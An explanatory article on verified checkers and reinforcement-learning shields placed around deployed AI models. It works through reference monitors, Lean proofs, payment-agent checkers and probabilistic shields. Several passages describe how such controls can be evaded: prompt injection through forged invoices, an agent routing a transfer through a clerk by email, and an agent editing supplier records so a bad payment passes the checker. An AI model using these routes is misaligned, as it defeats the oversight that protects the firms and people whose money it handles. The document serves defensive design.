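# Verified gatekeepers and shields around AI models already in use

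## Why check an AI model's actions instead of replacing the model?

In AI safety, a gatekeeper is a checker between an AI model and the outside world. When the model proposes an action, such as a bank transfer or a command to a valve, the gatekeeper checks it against a formal specification, a precise statement of which behaviour is acceptable, and passes it on only if it complies. The model itself can remain unverified. Several fields have developed this idea at the same time. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, build gatekeepers that they call shields. Control engineers pair an untrusted controller with a simple trusted one. The British research agency ARIA planned its Safeguarded AI programme around a gatekeeper. Security researchers now put similar checkers around agents, which are language models that act through software tools.

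Suppose a company has spent two years building an AI agent into its accounts department. The agent reads invoices, looks up suppliers in its records, draws up the payment run and submits it to the bank. It mostly works, but nobody at the company knows what the model would do with a forged invoice containing instructions addressed to it, and the agent can move money. The PYMNTS trade-press article *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) identifies this authority, rather than invented facts, as the main risk of finance agents, because an agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments combines in one identity powers that financial controls used to keep separate.

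The company could keep the agent as it is and accept the risk. It could replace the model with a better one, but nobody has verified that one either. It could retrain the model, which may make bad payments rarer but gives no assurance about untested situations. Or it could leave the model unchanged and check each payment before the money moves.

### Entrenchment and switching costs

Checking a deployed model's actions appeals most to an organisation that depends on the model so heavily that replacing it would be expensive, a state called entrenchment. Economists call the expense of replacement a switching cost. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces switching costs to any investment in one seller that a customer would have to repeat with another; when these costs are large, the first purchase locks the customer in. For AI models the term needs to be slightly broader.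 Here it means the money, time, retraining and risk involved in moving from one model to another, even when both come from the same seller, as they usually do. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) traced how open-source projects left models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had withdrawn, and found that only 8% of the moves with a stated destination went to a different provider.

Part of the work of replacing a model is changing its integrations, the code that connects it to everything around it. In Kim's data, the median move added 6 lines of code where an application only sent prompts, 63 where it was an agent with tools, 155 where it retrieved documents for the model to read, and 693 where the developers had fine-tuned their own model. For a software team, 63 lines is a small change, but the figures count only code, not the time a finance department would spend checking that the new agent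 pays the right people.

Prompts can also make a model hard to replace, because developers word them to suit a particular model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the makers of Tursio, an enterprise search product, built it on a 2023 version of GPT-4 and had to rework it over successive versions, developing a dedicated set of tests along the way. By contrast, *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that the old prompt carried over to new models surprisingly well for a question-answering service at the software company Verint, which handles about 5.3 million chats a month. Internal vetting for bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional hosting ruled out many models before any test, and two more failed because they could not keep to the required output format. Verint still found replacements that were at least as good and cheaper to run, so the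 work of switching is not always prohibitive.

Replacing a model also disrupts staff habits, which is harder to measure. Klemperer gives the effort of learning a new software package as a standard example of a switching cost. When the model changes, some of what a clerk has learned about which of the agent's drafts need a second look no longer applies. In banking, the approval rules are also unsettled. *Model Risk Management* (2026), guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and two other US bank regulators, covers the validation of models, including those bought from vendors. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new, and it doesn't count deterministic rule-based processes as models. It therefore probably covers neither a bank's payments agent nor a rule-based checker beside it.

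A company can't always keep its current model either. If it rents the model over the internet, it loses access when the provider switches the model off. Casey and colleagues estimate that models are retired and replaced roughly every twelve months.

### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies its specification for every input. A test runs the program on only some inputs and compares the results with what the programmer expected.

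Suppose the company approves a batch of payments and allows at most *q* of them to go to a corrected recipient. A checker keeps a count *c* of corrected payments, starting at zero. It lets a corrected payment through only if *c* is less than *q*, and then adds one to *c*. The specification is that *c* never exceeds *q*. This is true at the start, because zero does not exceed *q*. Now assume it is true before a request for a corrected payment arrives. If the checker refuses the request, *c* stays the same. If the checker accepts it, *c* was less than *q*, and since both are whole numbers, *c* + 1 is at most *q*. The limit therefore holds after every request, regardless of how many there are, what order they come in, or who or what sends them.

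Proofs about real programs can run to thousands of steps, and people make mistakes in them, so programmers write them in a form that a computer can check. In Lean 4, a programming language that is also a theorem prover, a small program called the kernel checks every step, so a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust the proof's author, whether human or machine.

Every verified checker depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that Google DeepMind researchers built around coding agents. Its trusted base consists of the operating system's kernel, the layer that traces what a command does, the temporary file system, the network proxy, the component that interprets the traces, and Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime.

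One obstacle to proving the same sort of thing about the model is stating what to prove. The counter's specification is a single inequality. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a harder case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts outside the conversation, so the specification would need a very detailed world model, a mathematical description of how actions change the environment.

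The other obstacle is the model's structure. The counter has one line of code that enforces the limit, and the proof relies on that line. A frontier language model consists of a vast number of numerical weights set by training, and none of them corresponds to a rule such as "never pay an unapproved account". A proof would have to trace every possible input through the arithmetic on those weights, and the next round of training would change the weights and invalidate the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that formal verification is often hard even for fairly simple programs, and they expect AI to make proofs much easier to find. People would still have to work out which theorem about the model captures good behaviour.

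### The action boundary and the reference monitor

The small program has to sit at the action boundary, the point where a model's output takes effect in the world, such as when the text of a payment request becomes a payment. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a typical cycle. The monitor intercepts and holds the agent's tool call, works out what state the call would produce, and checks that state against its rules. The tool runs if the state passes. Otherwise, the monitor discards the projected state and returns an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

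It can take some work to find the boundary at which to check an agent's actions. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) points out that authorisation, payment, settlement and delivery may involve different parties and happen at different times, so a company has to decide which of these steps to guard. The text of a coding agent's command may not show its effects, because a short instruction to run a script can cause file changes and network connections that are hard to predict. Sistla and colleagues therefore run each command in a disposable layer over the file system, record its effects, and make them permanent only if the rules allow. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor of tool calls covers only the actions an agent declares, so it puts its monitor where data enters and leaves the host machine.

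All of these designs descend from the reference monitor, which Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel assumed that some of those users would be malicious and able to run programs of their own. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

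1. The monitor must run on every attempt. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standards.
2. Nobody can be able to tamper with it, since a monitor that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise they have no way to know that it works in all cases.

Anderson showed how a commercial system of the day failed. The hardware of the HIS 635 computer confined each program to its own memory, but programs relied on a supervisor called GCOS III for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the confinement suspended. GCOS III could itself be counted as the monitor, but with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which Anderson considered far too many to check completely.

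A language model told to check its own actions does worse on every count. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which studies agents as if they were operating systems, explains why a rule in the prompt cannot serve as a reference monitor. The model receives the rule and the untrusted data in one stream of text, so a hostile passage in the data can override the rule, however carefully the rule is worded. Moving the check outside the model is necessary but, according to the study, not sufficient. The check must still cover every path, and if the monitor is a second language model, it still reads text that the agent controls.

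Anderson also warned that a system has little chance of becoming secure by retrofit, and a gatekeeper around a deployed model looks very much like a retrofit. The defence is that the gatekeeper does not try to repair the model and only controls its routes to the outside, but this fails if the gatekeeper misses a route. If the payments agent also has an email account, it can ask a clerk to make the transfer by hand, and the checker on the payment interface will never receive the request.

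### What a checker can and cannot guarantee

The first part of the case for gatekeepers is that a checker does not depend on the model's inner workings, so an organisation can keep the model it has. The proof about the counter supports this because it holds for any sender. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise say that a guarantee in their framework can hold even if the AI system remains uninterpretable. This appeals to an organisation that already depends on a model, whether or not adding a checker reduces that dependence in the long run.

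A checker's guarantee is limited by its specification and the information it has. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a finance agent with four payouts to make, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves the original recipients and one alternative for each payout, but allows at most one correction, meaning a switch to the alternative, across the batch. The business then decides to correct the recipient of the 12 units, but the payments fall due before the checker can verify that decision. An attacker who controls the agent sends the 12 units to the old recipient and one of the 4-unit payouts to its alternative. Each transfer has an approved recipient, the right amount and a valid signature, and the batch contains only one correction, but 16 of the 24 units go to the wrong recipients.

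The loss depends partly on the choice of rule. If the checker capped the total value of corrected payments instead of their number, the cap would have to be at least 12 to let the genuine correction through, and the attacker could then misdirect all 24 units. But Zheng and colleagues prove that no checker with the same information can keep the loss below 16 without refusing some legitimate batch, because the attacker's batch is identical to one that the payer approved in advance. Trustworthy information about the current plan, received before the payments fall due, would bring the loss to zero.

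Errors in the world model also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound: if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound guarantees only about a 37% chance that the property holds over a thousand steps.

The specification gap is the difference between what the specification forbids and what people want prevented. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a checker for agents' tool calls with a core proved in Lean, acknowledges that the checker cannot enforce a requirement missing from its rule set, and that a compromised directory can supply a wrong address even when the checker follows its lookup rule correctly. If the company's payments agent has permission to edit supplier records as well as submit payments, it can itself change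 the account number that the checker looks up, and the transfer will pass.

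## How does a shield stop a learning system from acting unsafely?

A payment that passes every check can still do harm because of an earlier step, for example if the agent has already changed the supplier's account number. Similarly, a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, so a checker that blocks only the final metre acts too late. To prevent this in reinforcement learning, a program uses a model of the environment to work out which situations still leave a safe way forward before the learning system starts. The shield then blocks any action that might lead out of those situations.

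### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, through repeated attempts at a task. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. The goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

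Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent has to balance exploration, trying new actions to gather information, against exploitation, repeating the actions that have worked best so far. Exploration is the obvious danger, because a penalty can teach an agent not to crash only after it has crashed.

### A shield for a water tank

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) adapted shields to reinforcement learning from earlier work on programs that respond continuously to inputs. The paper's main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy, but it doesn't know in advance how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1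 litres a second whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

The first step is to write these requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its operator G means "always" and X means "at the next step". The limits on the water level become G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The wear rule for closing is

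G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

When the valve closes, it must stay closed for at least three steps of one second each. A matching formula covers opening. Each of these formulas is a safety specification, meaning that any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. A requirement that the agent eventually finish some task would not qualify, because the agent might always finish it later.

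A program then translates the formulas into an automaton, a diagram of states and the permitted moves between them. Its six working states record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has held that setting for one second, two seconds, or three or more. Any forbidden move leads to an error state. The automaton distinguishes only three ranges of water level (below 1 litre, 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres) and treats the lowest and highest as errors, which makes it slightly stricter than the formulas.

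Building the shield also requires a coarse model of the tank, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. It divides the water level into 100 bands of one litre each and records which bands can follow which when the valve is open or closed. It leaves out the heater and contains no probabilities. The abstraction must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real tank can do, though it may also include changes that never happen.

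The program combines the automaton and the abstraction into a safety game between two players. One player, the environment, chooses how the level changes, within the limits of the abstraction. The other, the controller, chooses the valve setting and wins if the game never reaches an error. The game has 602 states: 600 for the combinations of 100 level bands and six valve states, one for errors, and one for behaviour that the abstraction rules out. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can avoid errors forever, whatever the environment does.

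To find this region, the program works backwards from failure. Suppose the valve has been closed for two seconds and the tank holds between 1 and 2 litres. Under the wear rule, the valve must stay closed for a third second, in which up to a litre may flow out. The level may then fall below 1 litre, so the program removes this state. If the valve has been closed for one second and the tank holds between 2 and 3 litres, the valve must again stay closed, and a second later the tank may be in the state just removed. The program therefore removes this state too. Now suppose the valve has been open for at least three seconds and the tank holds between 3 and 4 litres. Closing the valve could lead to a removed state, but leaving it open could not, so this state remains in the winning region and the shield forbids only closing the valve. The program repeats the process until it finds no more states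 to remove.

The limits can also be worked out by hand. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds. If 2 litres a second flow in and nothing flows out, the level rises by 6 litres, so it has to start below 94 to stay below 100. Once closed, the valve has to stay closed for three seconds, in which the tank may lose 3 litres, so the level has to start above 3 to stay above 0. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed blocks opening the valve above 93 litres and keeps an open valve from closing until the level reaches 4. The difference comes from the automaton's one-litre margins, since 93 + 6 = 99 and 4 − 3 = 1.

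These limits are enough to keep the tank safe indefinitely. Once the valve has been closed for three seconds, it can open, and the level can't fall while it is open because at least 1 litre a second flows in and at most 1 flows out. Once the valve has been open for three seconds, it can close, and the level can't rise while it is closed.

The general proof resembles the one for the payment counter. The system starts in the winning region. From any state in the region, whatever the environment does next, at least one action keeps the system inside, and the shield allows only such actions. The system therefore never reaches an error, and the agent always has an allowed action.

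### Minimum interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield restricts the agent as little as possible. A shield that dictated every action could also guarantee safety, but it would leave the agent nothing to learn. In the proof, they construct an environment for each blocked action that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far. In that environment, the action would carry some probability of a violation no matter what the agent did afterwards.

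This minimum depends on the abstraction, however, and a cruder model produces a shield that blocks more harmless actions. At 93.5 litres, opening the valve would bring the level to 99.5 at most, which the original formula permits, but the shield blocks it because of the automaton's margin. Or suppose the real tank always loses at least half a litre a second. Opening the valve would then add at most 4.5 litres and would be safe at any level below 95.5, but the shield would still block it above 93 because its model assumes there may be no outflow.

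The proof also requires the shield to block any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. Later designs allow a small probability of violation to give the learning system more freedom.

### Before or after the agent's choice

A longer version of the paper, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), describes two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of the actions that are safe in the current state before it chooses. A post-posed shield checks the action after the agent has chosen, passing a safe one on to the environment and replacing an unsafe one. At 95 litres with the valve closed, a preemptive shield would only let the tank's agent keep the valve closed. If the agent chose to open it, a post-posed shield would send "close" instead.

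A post-posed shield is more practical for a model already in use, because it works with a fixed policy and the agent needs no information about the shield. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) point out in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that it also works with any learning algorithm, whereas a preemptive shield requires one that can accept a changing list of actions. They add that correcting actions during training can bias what the agent learns.

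When more than one safe action is available, a post-posed shield may pick a replacement that is poor for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first safe action on the list and chooses one itself only if every ranked action is unsafe.

If the agent is still learning, someone must also decide what reward to record for an action the shield refused. One option is a penalty, which teaches the agent that the action was bad without letting it happen. The other is to credit the refused action with the reward the replacement earned, but then the agent has no reason to stop proposing it. Neither option ensures that the trained agent will avoid unsafe actions on its own, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

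Interference might also be expected to stop the agent from finding the best policy. Alshiekh and colleagues show that it need not, because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes will converge on this one, provided two conditions hold:

- The agent must be able to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the tank, this includes how long the valve has held its setting, since a request to close it has a different effect after one second than after three. For some simple specifications the environment's state is enough.
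- When the shield picks an action that the agent did not rank, it must draw from a probability distribution that stays the same over time. Otherwise the agent would face an environment whose rules kept changing.

The result preserves a guarantee that the algorithm already has, but adds none for algorithms that lack one, including many based on deep neural networks.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on six small tasks, using an ordinary desktop computer.

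| Task | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | 2 seconds | No crashes, and faster learning |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving obstacle | 0.6 seconds | No crashes, but the best route only in one configuration |
| Car driving around a block | 2 seconds | No crashes, and faster learning |
| Water tank | Under 1 second | Best policy reached much sooner |
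| Maze modelled on Pac-Man | Under 7 seconds | Maze cleared from the first attempt onwards |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Not reported | No violations, and about the same score |

The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the 9 × 9 grid, an agent trained with a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield never reached the maximum reward. A shield can speed up learning because the agent wastes no attempts on crashes and can learn about several actions in one step, including those the shield blocked.

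On the larger grid, the agent found the best route only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for the refused ones. Otherwise, it settled on a worse route. How the shield corrects actions can therefore affect performance even when safety is perfect. All six tasks are much simpler than most real environments, and the researchers had an exact model of the two grids.

### The policy and the model of the environment

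Developers can build a shield without using the agent's policy. In the game *Seaquest*, the agent was a deep neural network that received only images of the screen, and the researchers treated it as a black box. The shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen supply and number of divers on board from the game simulator. It made the submarine surface before the oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) also keeps the shield outside the learning rule, so developers can choose the learning algorithm freely. An organisation could replace the policy and keep the shield as long as the environment and the available actions stay the same.

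The shield depends on a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues call this dependence the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because, if the safety of an action depends on the state, the shield needs a model of how. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the tank's heater, but it has to include every possible change that affects safety.

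The proof makes this dependence explicit. If the environment does something that the model rules out, the game counts as a win for the controller, and the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a maintenance crew fits a new pump that delivers 3 litres a second. The old shield still permits the agent to open the valve at 93 litres, and within three seconds the tank could receive another 9 litres and overflow. The proof would still be correct, but only for the tank with the old pump.

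A good model is harder to build for a complicated machine such as a spacecraft, which may take thousands of variables to describe realistically. *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking* (Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian, 2024) reports that earlier spacecraft shields relied on transition probabilities that experts chose by intuition, which limited what the shields could guarantee. The paper instead generates the safety model from a physics simulator. In one example, the spacecraft takes pictures of the Earth but must never let its battery fall below 20%, or let the spinning wheels that turn it exceed 80% of their maximum speed. It can also switch to a mode that charges the battery or one that slows the wheels. The simulator is a firmer basis for the model than intuition, but any errors in it would carry over into the shield.

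### Continuous states

The tank's model has 100 level bands, but a robot's position or speed can take infinitely many values. A common solution is to divide the range of states into a grid and solve the safety game on its cells. A cell is safe if it contains no unsafe state and at least one action leads only to safe cells, wherever in the cell the system starts. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this automatically. A shield for the grid is provably also a shield for the original system, provided the tool has correctly identified which cells the system can reach from each cell.

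Uppaal Coshy builds a shield by dividing a system's possible states into cells and working out which cells each action can lead to. No algorithm can always determine this for the general class of systems that the tool accepts, so the tool estimates it by simulation. In one example, a player decides every tenth of a second whether to try to hit a bouncing ball. The ball must never come to rest, and the player can reach it only at a height of four metres or more. With four sample values for height and four for speed, the tool simulates the ball from 16 points in each cell. If an action can lead to a dangerous cell but none of the simulations reaches it, the shield may allow that action. Users can take more samples and run a statistical test on the finished shield, but this does not prove that the shield is safe for every possible motion of the ball.

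The user must also decide whether a ball falling faster than the highest speed on the grid counts as safe. If it counts as unsafe, the shield stops the player from hitting a ball that is already moving fast. If it counts as safe, the shield blocks fewer actions, but nothing beyond the edge of the grid has been checked.

Some shields work directly with continuous states and actions and look for a safe action close to the one the agent proposed. They can fail when their safety rules conflict. A robot in a dead end, for example, might have one rule against moving forward and others against turning left or right, leaving no allowed action. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, verify in advance that a shield can produce a safe action in every state, a property called realizability.

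### Ready-made tools

Shields are little used in practice in reinforcement learning, and Pranger and Könighofer give two reasons. Tempest, the existing tool for computing shields in probabilistic environments, was hard to connect to the Python programs that most researchers use to train agents. Users also had to write the model of the environment in a specialised language that few of those researchers knew.

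Their library TempestPy removes the first obstacle. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a maximum acceptable risk, and a few lines of Python compute the shield and place it around the training environment. To address the second obstacle, they offer MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds whose models the software generates automatically.

In one of these worlds, an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava and has a 10% chance of sliding north or south, depending on the slope. Pranger and Könighofer tried shields with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% and averaged the results over five training runs. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava. Without one, it learned the task reasonably well but fell in throughout training. In another world, an opponent patrols the route to the goal. The shielded agent learned to get past the opponent, while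 the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it and was caught more and more often.

Outside these grid worlds, someone still has to build the model. The user also has to write a function that translates what the agent observes into a state of the model. An error in that function would make the shield look up the wrong state and approve the wrong actions, so the function is part of the trusted base. TempestPy also lists every state individually, which restricts it to small problems for now.

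### Uncertain and learned models

Most shields rely on prior knowledge of the part of the environment that matters for safety, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work. Without that knowledge, researchers can estimate the transition probabilities from data. The simplest method treats the observed frequency of each outcome as its true probability, but these estimates may be badly wrong when there is little data.

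Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute a range for each probability instead. Their shield permits only behaviour that would be safe enough even if an opponent picked the worst values within these ranges. If an outcome never occurred in *N* trials, their formula puts the upper limit on its probability at 1 − (τ/2)^(1/*N*), where τ is the accepted chance that the range is wrong. With τ = 0.05, ten trials without an accident are consistent with an accident rate of up to 31%. After 20,000 such trials, the limit is about 0.02%. The ranges in an actual shield are wider, because the overall chance of error has to cover all transitions together.

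Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield permits is safe enough in the worst case. Under further assumptions, they also prove that the shield excludes no policy that meets this standard and would earn noticeably more reward. They tested the shield on three kinds of task, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state and an overall confidence of 95%. The robust shields met the required safety level whenever there was enough data to build one. Shields based on observed frequencies often missed that level with small and moderate samples, though their agents often earned high rewards. The robust shields were overcautious when data was scarce and interfered less as the data grew.

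Sampling cannot prove that an accident is impossible, however many trials pass without one. The researchers therefore have to assume either that they know which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. The guarantee does not cover a rare failure that breaks this assumption.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues get their samples from a simulator. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that must gather the data while it learns. They assume that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. By default, their program re-estimates the probabilities and recomputes the shield after every 1,000 training episodes.

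In one of the five test environments, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well and must avoid crashing into it. Over 100 repetitions, the final policy of an unshielded agent was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, compared with about 4% for an agent with the adaptive shield. A shield computed from the true probabilities did about as well, at 4.5%. The average rewards were 30.35 without a shield, 8.27 with the adaptive shield and 19.86 with the true probabilities. The adaptive shield, which relies on a learned model, was therefore about as safe as the one computed from the true probabilities, but its agent earned less than half the reward.

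The winning region in the water-tank game covers the whole future, but the adaptive shield checks only a fixed number of steps ahead. In another environment, the agent chooses at a crossroads between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows its choice for 100 steps. The final policy was never unsafe when the shield looked 100 steps ahead, but when it looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the policy was unsafe 40.1% of the time, the same rate as with no shield.

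An adaptive shield can also prevent its own improvement. At the start, the program has no data and most actions look dangerous, so the shield blocks them, and the agent never collects the data that would show some of them are harmless. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield whenever it explores at random, which happens on 5% of steps. This does little harm in a simulation, but real equipment would occasionally carry out actions that the shield had blocked.

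## Can a shield keep risk low without blocking safe behaviour?

The shield for the water tank could rule out an overflow because its model put firm limits on the flow of water. Many environments have no such limits. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone, which cannot be guaranteed to avoid a collision if other aircraft fly erratically enough. Sensors and motors raise a similar problem because they seldom fail but can cause a catastrophe when they do. Assuming that they never fail is too optimistic, but if they can fail at any moment in the model, the drone has no safe way to fly.

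A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to an accident, however unlikely, so it would block every action if each carried a one-in-a-million risk of disaster. The usual remedy is to limit the probability of a violation over a fixed period, such as one flight or one battery charge. Könighofer and colleagues point out that without a fixed period the problem returns, because an event with a small chance of happening at each step will almost certainly happen eventually.

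A shield that allows some risk can work better than one that allows none. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package among buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind would push it off course. Their shields looked 20 steps ahead and allowed a risk of 0%, 3% or 5%. With the 0% shield, the drone learned to fly around a building, which lowered its reward. With the other two, it flew between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone. It also learned faster and got more reward than with the 0% shield or no shield, though lower risk limits led to fewer collisions.

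### The δ-shield

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, developed a shield for environments of this kind, now known as the δ-shield. It compares two numbers. *V* is the lowest risk of a violation that the agent can achieve from its current state. *Q* is the lowest risk it can still achieve after taking the proposed action. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, state the rule as follows: the shield allows the action if

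δ × *Q* ≤ *V*,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action passes if it at most doubles the lowest attainable risk. With δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. An earlier version of the work, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), stores the shield as a lookup table, so that users can change δ while the system is running.

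The rule checks each step separately and sets no limit on total risk. Heck and colleagues illustrate this with a three-stage process. In each of the first two stages, the agent chooses between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of immediate failure. The last stage has an unavoidable 10% chance of failure. The lowest attainable risk is therefore 10% throughout, and taking one risky action raises the risk to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. With δ = 0.5, the rule allows the risky action at the first stage because half of 19% is less than 10%, and allows it again at the second stage for the same reason. An agent that takes the risky action both times fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

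Heck and colleagues introduce the example with a limit of 10%, which even one risky action exceeds. Their later limit of 20% illustrates the problem better because it allows either risky action alone but not both.

Könighofer and colleagues discuss a case where the risk limit is 10% over four steps, and an agent meets it by taking a certain risky action at most once. Their shield allows the action whenever the agent could still keep the future risk within 10% by behaving safely afterwards. It repeats this calculation at every step, so an agent can take the risky action each time and exceed the limit. The researchers knowingly accept this because they consider it too conservative to refuse the action to an agent that has already taken it once, since that would restrict the agent because of a danger that has already passed.

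The right view depends on what the limit is for. A pilot choosing the next manoeuvre has no reason to count risks the drone has already survived. But a company that has promised regulators that at most one flight in ten will crash must count them, because its promise also covers the flights that crashed.

The δ-shield can also be too strict. If the lowest attainable risk is zero, then δ × *Q* is greater than *V* for any action with nonzero risk, so the shield blocks as much as a classical one for every δ above zero. An additive variant avoids this by comparing the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio, but it doesn't limit the total risk either.

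Dividing the limit among the steps can restore the guarantee. *RECREG* (2026) describes a shield that switches between the agent's policy and a safe one, and gives each step its own risk budget. If the safe policy meets the overall limit from the start and the budgets add up to no more than that limit, the whole run stays within it. This holds because the probability of at least one of several accidents is never more than the sum of their probabilities. But a fixed division can be wasteful. If a 10% limit is spread evenly over 50 steps, each step gets 0.2%, so the agent can't take a useful action with a 5% risk even if it takes no other risk in the whole run.

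### The impossibility theorem

A shield with a memory of the whole run might seem able to avoid both faults. Heck and colleagues prove that it cannot always do so. They define a shield very generally, as any rule that takes the history of the run and the agent's next choice, and returns either that choice or a replacement. The history includes the states, the actions and the probabilities with which the agent chose them. It does not include what the agent would have done in states it never reached. They then define two properties:

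- A shield is safe if every policy, however reckless, stays within the risk limit once the shield is in place.
- A shield is maximally permissive if it never changes a choice made by a policy that was already within the limit.

When the risk limit is zero, classical shields keep risk within the limit without blocking safe behaviour. According to the theorem, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield does both.

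Take a limit of 0.5. From the starting state, chance sends the agent to state L or state R, each with probability 0.5. In both states the agent can choose a harmless action, after which nothing bad happens, or a harmful one, which leads to the bad state with certainty. There are four ways to behave without randomising:

| Action in L | Action in R | Probability of harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
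| Harmless | Harmless | 0 | Yes |
| Harmful | Harmless | 0.5 | Yes |
| Harmless | Harmful | 0.5 | Yes |
| Harmful | Harmful | 1 | No |

Suppose the agent has reached L and proposes the harmful action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the policy in the second row, which is within the limit. A maximally permissive shield must therefore allow the harmful action in L and, by the same argument with the third row, in R. It then never interferes with the policy in the last row, which causes harm every time. No shield can avoid this by examining the history more closely, because the second and last policies differ only in R. A run that reaches L never visits R, so its history up to that point is the same under both policies.

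The construction works for other limits too. For a limit of 10%, the starting state can lead to harm with probability 5%, to L and R with probability 5% each, and to safety otherwise. One harmful choice brings the total probability of harm to exactly 10%, and two bring it to 15%.

Some loss of safe behaviour can therefore be unavoidable. The example already assumes a perfect model of the environment and unlimited computing power, so better sensors, more data or faster hardware would not help. The loss arises because a shield observes only what happens in one run, while a probability limit depends on everything that might happen. The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss will be in a given application or which safe policies will be affected.

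### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues propose three ways to work within the theorem's limits. Their optimistic shield keeps maximal permissiveness but weakens the safety guarantee. It keeps a running total of the extra risk that the agent takes during a run. At each step, it multiplies *Q* − *V* by the probability of having reached that point and adds the result to the total. The shield allows the choice if the total is no more than the limit minus the lowest risk attainable at the start.

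In the three-stage process with a limit of 20%, the shield allows 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 of added risk. The first risky action adds 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield allows it. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, bringing the total to 0.171, so the shield blocks it. This shield therefore blocks the combination that a δ-shield allows. It fails in the example with L and R, because the harmful action adds 0.5 in either state, and risk added in a run through L doesn't count towards the total for a run through R. The shield guarantees only that the choices along any single run could have come from some safe policy.

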